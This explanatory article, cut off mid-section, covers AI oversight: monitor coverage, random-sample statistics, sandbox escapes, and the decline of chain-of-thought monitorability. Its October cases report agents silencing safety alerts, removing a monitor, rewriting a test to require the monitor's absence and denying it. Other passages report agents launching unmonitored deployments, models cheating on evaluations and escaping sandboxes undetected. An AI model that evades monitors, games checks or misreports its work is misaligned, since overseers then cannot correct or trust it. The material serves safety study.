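By late October, the system covered every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

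A different version applies when outside customers use tools with models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. The system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these cases, which protects customers' privacy but relies on the user to judge a problem that the user may have caused.

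For customers outside the company, the monitor covers requests with tools made through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers, but not those made through the older Chat Completions interface. The monitor can also have less context for customers whose agreements require OpenAI to keep none of their data.

### What a random 5% of unflagged traffic can find

A probe learns from examples, and OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. To find out what they miss, it sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. Suppose the probes always miss some behaviour. If it occurs *n* times, the chance that at least one instance reaches the reviewer is

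1 − 0.95^*n*

| Times the behaviour occurs | Chance that the reviewer sees it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

This works well for a mild, frequent fault. If agents exaggerate their test results in one session in 1,000, and the probes clear 10,000 sessions a day, there will be about ten cases a day. The reviewer will almost certainly receive at least one within six days. OpenAI could then train the probes to recognise the fault.

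The sample has a 5% chance of including a single severe act, such as the theft of a model's weights. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reviewing 95% of the unflagged traffic, and the probes would then save almost no reviewing. Detecting a severe act that happens only once therefore requires a monitor that covers all the traffic.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful case in the sample. If it catches only 80% of them, each occurrence has a 4% chance of detection, and a 95% chance of detection takes 74 occurrences instead of 59. If OpenAI samples whole sessions rather than individual actions, an agent that repeats the same act 59 times in one session still has only a 5% chance of being selected.

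The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many cases the probes miss, because each case found in it represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. If the reviewer finds three, the best estimate is 60, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175. If the reviewer finds none, the probes could still have missed up to about 59.

Rare harms remain difficult to measure even with a sample this large. In the earlier example, 10 of the roughly 990,000 sessions that Monitor A did not flag were harmful. A 5% sample of those unflagged sessions would contain about 49,500 and have a 40% chance of including at least one harmful session. A reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 495 false alarms on that sample.

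The sample also uses computing time. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and adding a random 5% of the rest would nearly double the second stage's workload, to 10.2% of traffic. This may be justified because an agent that has learned to avoid triggering the probes still can't predict which of its sessions the reviewer will read.

### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the activity from the July breach. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

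The result shows that the new system can detect the kind of behaviour that went unmonitored in July. It is weak evidence about other incidents, because OpenAI ran the test itself on one case it already understood. A monitor that caught only half of such escapes would pass a one-case test half the time.

OpenAI may also have tuned the monitor on the same events. In its August account, OpenAI said it had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the types of behaviour in this incident. If the October system inherited those improvements, the replay was close to testing the monitor on its training material.

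The replay also leaves out the human response. The breach began in an evaluation, and under the rules described in October, an alert from an evaluation can page people only during working hours. A 30-hour margin is long enough for an alert to wait overnight on a weekday, but an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. An automatic pause would remove this weakness if it worked reliably.

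A real escape on Sunday 20 September provided better evidence of how quickly OpenAI detects and reviews such incidents. During a training run, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour, so the same alert from an evaluation might have had to wait until Monday.

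OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the breach, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company has since built a control that stops a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI put the control in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own way of shutting down. With a control that fast, most of the delay in responding to a problem comes from detecting it and deciding what to do.

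However, the September case provides little evidence about the monitors' recall. OpenAI knows about the escape because its monitors detected it, and any escape they missed would not appear in the record.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many cases the Sol monitors missed.

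Outside researchers have examined only an earlier version of the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities in a three-week pilot review that began on 21 July. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Diario TI reports that METR corrected its notice on 29 October because one fix was still in progress.

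### Agents that weakened monitors in October

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened monitors. OpenAI said the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. In both cases, the agent considered in its reasoning whether to keep the safeguard.

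The first case, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), occurred on 3 October and involved GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher asked the agent to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. The software it was working on included a misalignment monitor, which stalled. The agent first concluded that the ban on posting did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent handling part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts.

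The main agent then reversed its conclusion and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The subagent emptied the recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor continued to record its findings, but no alerts reached anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

The second case occurred three days later and involved GPT-6 Astra. A user asked the agent to copy part of a reference program without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference code had no monitor, and both agents treated that as permission to remove the monitor.

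The agents also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent, so the test would have failed if an engineer had later restored the monitor. Astra did not mention the monitor when it reported that the work was finished, and when the user asked directly, it denied having removed the monitor.

In the first case, the monitor still worked, but its alerts no longer reached anyone. In the second, the monitor and the test that protected it failed together because the same agent could edit both. A second safeguard adds little protection if the agent has the same access to it as to the first.

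OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, P0, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and it did not stop either run automatically. The ratings are understandable if severity means the damage already done, because neither agent attacked anything. But a severity scale for agents should probably also count lost protection as a harm in its own right, because removing a monitor hides whatever happens next, which could be much worse than the removal.

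According to Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026), Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the agents had weakened monitors in the code they were editing but had not disabled the monitoring of their own sessions. He thought disabling Codex's own monitor would be much harder. OpenAI had also not seen a model remove monitoring while openly stating that it meant to act against human goals. Williams was still concerned that the models could make changes that weaken oversight.

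Help Net Security also reports several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI still monitored the agent, but not the work it had started. In this way, an agent can reduce the share of traffic covered in the coverage formula without touching any existing monitor. A company that reports coverage therefore has to know about everything its agents launch.

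### Why the agents did it, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI has said it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. One possibility is that the models don't understand why monitoring matters and treat it like any other software that gets in the way. The other is that they tend to avoid monitoring in particular and look for reasons to justify doing so.

The details could support either view. The Sol agent had already worked out that the rule about Slack did not cover safety alerts, so confusion alone doesn't easily explain its later reversal. But the monitor had stalled, and an agent eager to finish its task had a practical reason to remove it. Astra's false denial is worrying, but an agent that had broken an instruction might also hide the removal of an ordinary component.

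OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations to distinguish between the two explanations. It could, for example, give an agent the same ambiguous instruction twice, once where following it loosely would remove a safety monitor and once where it would remove something unimportant, such as a usage counter. If the agent removed the monitor much more often, that would point to a specific tendency to avoid oversight. OpenAI also plans to examine agents' activations and to restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice.

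OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, a check it already required for all internal Codex use, to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review can stop such an attempt before it takes effect, which a reviewer who reads the session later cannot do.

The company also plans to require a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. Work would then stop if its monitor was missing, much as a reactor's source-range trip stays on until the intermediate range is working. METR had argued for similar priorities on 6 October, the day of the Astra case. It said that developers should treat the tools that record what their systems do as critical to security, because AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour.

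### Broader coverage in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and its frontier models in most other internal and external settings. As described, this closes the largest gap from July, provided the company's list of deployments includes those its agents start themselves.

OpenAI concluded from the July breach that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain a highly capable model. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It has also decided that frontier training should have no live internet access. It enforces this with virtual machines and network barriers, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through them. Once employees begin to use a model, the model needs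 broader access to be useful, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls over what it can do.

Another OpenAI post, *How we measure alignment*, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe. It adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI learns less about what the model would have done next. Models are also hard to compare because the users and tasks keep changing.

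OpenAI searches for the rarest failures by giving auditor agents a large amount of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings until the model misbehaves. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would have detected and contained the same behaviour.

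Auditing tests a monitor against a single severe act better than a random 5% sample does, because auditors can produce many examples of something that might happen once a year in normal use. The results still depend on what the auditors think to try and on whether the model behaves naturally during the audit. OpenAI compared production use with similar test cases and found that models which often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often a model would ignore a warning in production.

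## Reading a model's reasoning, a signal that can weaken

In both of OpenAI's October cases, the agents wrote out the reasoning that led them to weaken a monitor, so investigators could follow it. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can sometimes detect an intention before the agent acts on it, which a network log cannot do. What it can detect depends on what the model writes as well as on the quality of the monitor. During 2026, several leading models became harder to monitor this way.

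*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations, had warned that a model's reasoning may be a fragile signal and that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour. The paper recommended monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before it writes anything. For a longer calculation, it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. The text is then part of the calculation, so a monitor that reads it sees some of what the model needed to reach its answer.

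A model can do a short task in its activations, without writing out its reasoning. How much reasoning an act requires depends little on its severity. Breaking into a well-defended network may take dozens of steps that depend on one another, but deleting a company's database may take one command. A monitor that reads reasoning can therefore detect the break-in more easily than the deletion.

Models often write down more of their reasoning than they need to, partly because of how developers train them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that the company treats the chain of thought as a private space during training and doesn't penalise the model for what it writes there. This makes the reasoning more candid, but reasoning that a model writes out of habit is a less dependable signal than reasoning it has to write to complete the task.

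Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. However, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that an unmentioned hint may still influence the written steps.

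### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it lied or used a hint. It depends on both the agent and the monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways reasoning text can fail: it may lack the relevant information, or it may contain it in a form the monitor can't understand. The text can leave out steps the monitor already knows. For example, a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow a model's multiplication of two long numbers even if the model doesn't write that step.

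The original set had 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three kinds:

| Kind of evaluation | What the researchers do | What the monitor must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing, such as adding a hint | Whether the change explains the model's answer |
| Process | Choose problems with only a few possible solutions | Which solution the model used |
| Outcome property | Choose tasks where they can check the result, such as whether code cheats its tests | Whether the result has that property |

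The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Monitor A from the earlier example, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%, would score 0.89. If its false-positive rate rose to 10%, its score would fall only to 0.81, even though it would raise ten times as many false alarms. A high score is therefore good evidence that the reasoning contains information, but weak evidence that a monitor is precise enough to deploy.

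Intervention tests need a further correction. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times without a hint and gives a certain wrong answer 6 times. With a hint that suggests the wrong answer, it gives that answer 21 times out of 30. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two rates, then

effect of the hint = *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The hint accounts for about 15 of the 21 wrong answers (0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71%). A monitor shouldn't be penalised for finding no trace of the hint in the other six.

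Even when a hint has no effect, random variation makes it appear to have one about half the time. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 samples in each condition to decide whether an effect is real and the other 12 to score the monitor. This correction changed an earlier result about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor little to detect.

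### Where reasoning adds range

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. Extra computing power also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

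Reading a model's reasoning works poorly for some behaviours, which matters to anyone relying on it to cover a wide range. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible. A model may not need to plan in order to agree with a user, so its written reasoning may contain no sign of sycophancy.

Models can also cheat while leaving little trace in their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often did not reason about cheating, and some wrote hardly anything for the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, they identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

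| Behaviour | Models | What the reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| Using a hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 | A mention of the hint in 25% and 39% of cases |
| Sycophancy, on Scruples | OpenAI's models | Very little |
| Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | Five leading models | Often nothing |
| Suspecting a test, during one evaluation | Six models studied by OpenAI | A written suspicion in 57% to 84% of attempts |
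| Suspecting a test, during real Codex use | The same study | A written suspicion in 5% to 24% of the sessions analysed |
| Breaking the rules in a security simulation | GPT-6 Astra | More misses, up from 19% to 51% |

The most surprising result comes from a test in which AISI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

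OpenAI's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) doesn't explain the increase or say how many records the comparison used. The reasoning may have given the monitor plausible excuses for actions it would otherwise have flagged. The published comparison also lacks false-positive rates, so it doesn't rule out that the monitor became less likely to flag anything at all.

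If the higher miss rate is real, two monitors running in parallel may work better, one reading only actions and the other only reasoning. Together they would miss no more than the 19% that the actions-only monitor misses alone.

### What AISI measured in December 2026

AISI tests leading models before their release, and it uses some of those tests to track how easy the models are to monitor. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results:

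| Property | Earlier models | Recent models | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working | Problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes, for GPT-6 Astra | – |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning when told to | Less able | More able | Models struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words |
| Leaving the weakest simulated sandbox without an alarm | Less than 15% of attempts | 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for an unnamed developer's model, codenamed DERWENT | The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions |

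The mathematics result shows how much a model can work out before it has to write anything. The times are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need, so they measure the difficulty of the problems rather than the speed of the model. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may have little in common with planning a cyberattack.

An outside test on a wider set of tasks supports the general finding. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the task length at which Astra succeeded half the time without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

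In the sandbox test, the monitor saw only the models' actions, so the 45% does not directly measure the value of reading reasoning. It does suggest that a monitor without access to the reasoning would also miss more than it used to. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards off, in the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, so the rate for the released product could be much lower.

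The results also raise doubts about how far any test of monitors applies to real use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can make a monitor look better or worse than it will be after release. AISI also explicitly instructed models to omit content in its tests, and the report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

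AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

### GPT-6 Astra, which seems safer but is harder to monitor

OpenAI had already acknowledged a decline in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model more than 13,000 tasks that measured controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what the reasoning should contain. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

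| Model | Tasks on which it changed its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

High controllability gives a developer less reason to trust reasoning that looks harmless, though it doesn't mean that a model hides anything. There was also more direct evidence of a problem. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning after OpenAI told it that a monitor would read the text, and some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

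Other results were better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for more severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was more resistant to jailbreaks. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. But fewer flags don't prove that a model is safer, because the count also depends on the monitor's recall.

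Even if Astra misbehaved as often as its predecessor, correct flags would fall by half if the monitor were half as likely to catch each case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges part of this problem. In an update on 9 September, OpenAI said that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

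The Stack reports that AISI's independent review also found Astra more opaque than earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found it "extremely concerning" that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026).

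Astra's reasoning still had some use, and the reviewer layer in OpenAI's monitoring system still reads it. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records or weaken monitors, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. This is encouraging, but cases with transparent reasoning are also the easiest to find.

### Why the signal weakens

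AISI had set out the likely causes in May in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. The paper identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, several of which affect the chain of thought.

Larger and better-trained models can do more reasoning before writing anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity (more accurate text prediction) reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reducing perplexity is one of developers' main goals, so ordinary progress could make chains of thought less useful for monitoring without anyone intending it.

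Reinforcement learning can weaken the signal in another way. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce good-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. Limits on length may also encourage it to write less. In December 2025, OpenAI examined two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability. The November 2026 study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase controllability. The two studies used different measures, so the second doesn't overturn the first. However, OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

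Training pressure can also be accidental. OpenAI tries to avoid grading models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but discovered that it had done so for some models. It concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly reassuring. The reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

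A new architecture could remove the text that monitors read, in which case better text monitors would not help. Most current models reason and store memories in words, but a future model might pass lists of numbers from one step to the next, or keep learning after release by changing its own weights. The experts disagreed about whether this "latent" reasoning will replace reasoning in words.

They disagreed about three other questions. The first was how far models will develop concepts with no human equivalent, which could make both their text and their activations harder to interpret. The second was whether honeypots, staged opportunities for a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence when the model may recognise that they are staged. The third was whether a model trained to be open with its overseers will stay open after release or will only learn to appear open during training.

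### Whether developers can preserve it

There is a good case for protecting the signal. Taylor and colleagues call reasoning text the most informative source for monitors today and judge the alternatives too immature to replace it. Taylor, giving his own view, thought that when current AI systems deliberately did something bad, people could usually catch them, often by reading their reasoning.

Developers can also preserve this signal by not training on the reasoning, keeping memory in readable text and measuring monitorability in every new model. OpenAI committed in April 2026 to publishing such measurements in its system cards as long as reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators verify reports on how many steps each company's most capable models, including those used only internally, can take without producing readable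 text.

OpenAI found two further options. The first is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor. This takes more computing and slightly lowers performance, a trade-off OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The second is for a monitor to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint. The reasoning the model writes before replying tends to reveal more than the reply. This takes extra computing only when a case needs a closer look, but OpenAI has tried only a few kinds of question.

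The main arguments against relying on the signal concern incentives and how quickly models change. A company that accepts the monitorability tax gives up some performance to keep its model's reasoning informative, while its competitors may not. Some safety methods also conflict with preserving the signal. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might be worth using even if it makes the reasoning less informative. Controllability rose from 1.7% to 60.9% between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra, so a monitor tested on one model may have very different recall on the next.

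The evidence supports continuing to read models' reasoning, but developers need to measure the monitor's recall again on each model, for each kind of behaviour, because figures from an older model may not hold. Long, complicated plans are likely to stay visible in the reasoning longest. Reasoning monitors are weakest at catching severe acts that need little planning, so monitors that read other evidence should cover those acts first.

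### Layers that lose range together

If a model reviewer, an investigating agent and a human reader all rely on the same reasoning text, all three become weaker when the model's reasoning becomes less revealing, even though a developer might count them as three layers. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced model typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning, so this shared reliance is probably common.

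Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the harmful sessions in which the reasoning reveals the harm, and none of the others. A network monitor catches 60% of harmful sessions whatever the reasoning contains. The monitors run in parallel, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Monitors | Harm caught when 95% of harmful sessions have revealing reasoning | Harm caught when 50% do |
|---|---|---|
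| One reviewer | 86% | 45% |
| Two reviewers | 94% | 50% |
| Five reviewers | 95% | 50% |
| One reviewer and the network monitor | 94% | 78% |

With the older model, adding a second reviewer appears as useful as adding a network monitor. But with the new model, two reviewers miss half the harmful sessions, while a reviewer paired with a network monitor misses 22%. By Yang's measure, the two reviewers fall from about 1.5 equivalent layers with the older model to 1.1 with the new one. Adding three more reviewers does almost nothing, because none of them can read reasoning the model hasn't written down.

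The network monitor gives this protection only if it checks every session. The cross-check against network logs in OpenAI's system does not check every session, because it comes after the model reviewer.

Monitors can share weaknesses even when the model's reasoning is informative. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. AISI also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A monitor from another company would therefore have been a useful check.

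Taylor and colleagues recommend in their May report that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training and use them to check the others. The sources kept out should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the others. Activations are an obvious candidate, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read them. But activations and reasoning come from the same model, so a change in architecture or training could weaken both as evidence.

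## Where the comparison with physical sensors holds and where it fails

A reactor's detectors also get all their evidence from one source, the neutrons that leak from its core. Operators can still rely on them because four conditions hold. The detectors measure one quantity on one scale, most of their faults have unrelated causes, engineers can check the readings against the plant's heat output, and neutrons do not change their behaviour in response to being counted. AI monitors meet the first three conditions only in part, and the fourth often fails outright. Some reactor practices still work for AI because they need only one or two of these conditions.

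### One scale from mild to severe

During a reactor start-up, the flux must pass through the lower ranges before it reaches full power, so a low reading rules out high power. Misbehaviour need not progress from mild to severe. An agent can delete a customer's database without ever having been rude, so a week of polite replies is no evidence that the database is safe. Staggering the sensitivity of several monitors therefore works only for things that vary by degree. One example is a classifier's confidence that a request is about hacking, which Google's two thresholds divide into ranges much as a reactor's instruments divide the flux.

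The probability that a model shows one particular behaviour is also a matter of degree, and researchers have had some success in forecasting it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that a model that refuses a request once may still comply if someone repeats the request often enough. They call the share of replies that show the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful reply and still reveal that the worst query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. In a larger set of queries, the worst one will usually be worse. The team found that this growth often follows

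−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. They estimated the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60.

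Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 dangerous biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they predicted 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical method. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

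The team also ran a smaller and more realistic test, sampling whole replies and checking them for a key ingredient. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They had similar success with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

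*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to estimate how likely a dangerous query is to turn up. If a share *q* of queries exceeds some level of risk, the chance of meeting at least one among *n* new queries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in 10,000, that chance is 63% over 10,000 queries and nearly 100% over 100,000.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a sign of how close a model is to producing the behaviour, which would be the nearest AI equivalent of a reactor's start-up rate. Rate alarms carry over well when a monitor keeps counting the same thing, such as one user's flagged messages each week. But a forecast based on elicitation probabilities predicts rare instances of a behaviour from less rare instances of the same behaviour, so a forecast about chlorine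 gas cannot predict whether the same model will steal a password.

### Heinrich's triangle

A developer would learn much more from monitoring mild behaviour if frequent mild faults predicted rare, severe faults of a different kind. Workplace safety specialists have argued about the same idea for decades. Herbert Heinrich wrote in 1931 that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers took this ratio, usually drawn as a triangle, to mean that minor accidents predict major ones and that preventing the minor ones will prevent the major ones.

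Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* collects some of the objections to Heinrich's triangle. One specialist, Howe, thought Heinrich had probably reported bad data accurately. Taubitz, General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s, noticed that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. According to the article, he found senior managers' belief in the triangle a huge barrier to getting them to see this. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that minor and major accidents have few causal links, if any, so effort spent on minor ones diverts attention from the most dangerous work.

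Some evidence also supports the triangle. ISHN's *The safety triangle* describes a study by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which found that less severe events in a mine can help predict a later death there.

Both sides may be right, because one event can predict another without causing it. A mine that neglects its equipment will probably have more minor injuries and more deaths, but handing out gloves would reduce only the minor injuries. Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, whereas a slip on a wet floor has little in common with an explosion.

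For AI, the equivalent of a neglected mine is a tendency that contributes to both small and serious incidents. OpenAI's agents may have one. In March 2026, OpenAI attributed its agents' attempts to get around restrictions to eagerness to finish their tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to find answers for the tasks they had been given. Training might also create such a tendency if a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests learns to disregard rules more generally. But the link between petty cheating and, say, helping a stranger make a nerve agent is much less obvious.

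Suppose eagerness causes 300 mild incidents and one severe incident a year, while a separate weakness causes one severe incident a year and no mild ones. If training removes 90% of the eagerness, mild incidents fall from 300 to 30, but severe ones fall only from 2 to an average of 1.1. A developer who relied on the old ratio of 150 mild incidents to each severe one would expect a severe incident every five years but would get about one a year.

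The mining study had data from many mines over several years. An AI developer releases a few models a year and, with luck, has very few severe incidents, so it has little data to test whether the rates of mild and severe behaviour rise and fall together. Until it has more, a fall in mild flags is a good sign for mild behaviour but only weak evidence about anything else, including severe behaviour.

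Operators distrust an instrument that reads at the end of its scale, and the same caution applies to AI monitors. A classifier's score of zero may mean that a message is harmless, or that the harm is too faint for the classifier to register. At the other end, a monitor that catches all 50 harmful examples in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 7%, and two monitors that both score 100% may differ a great deal on harder cases.

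### Independent failure

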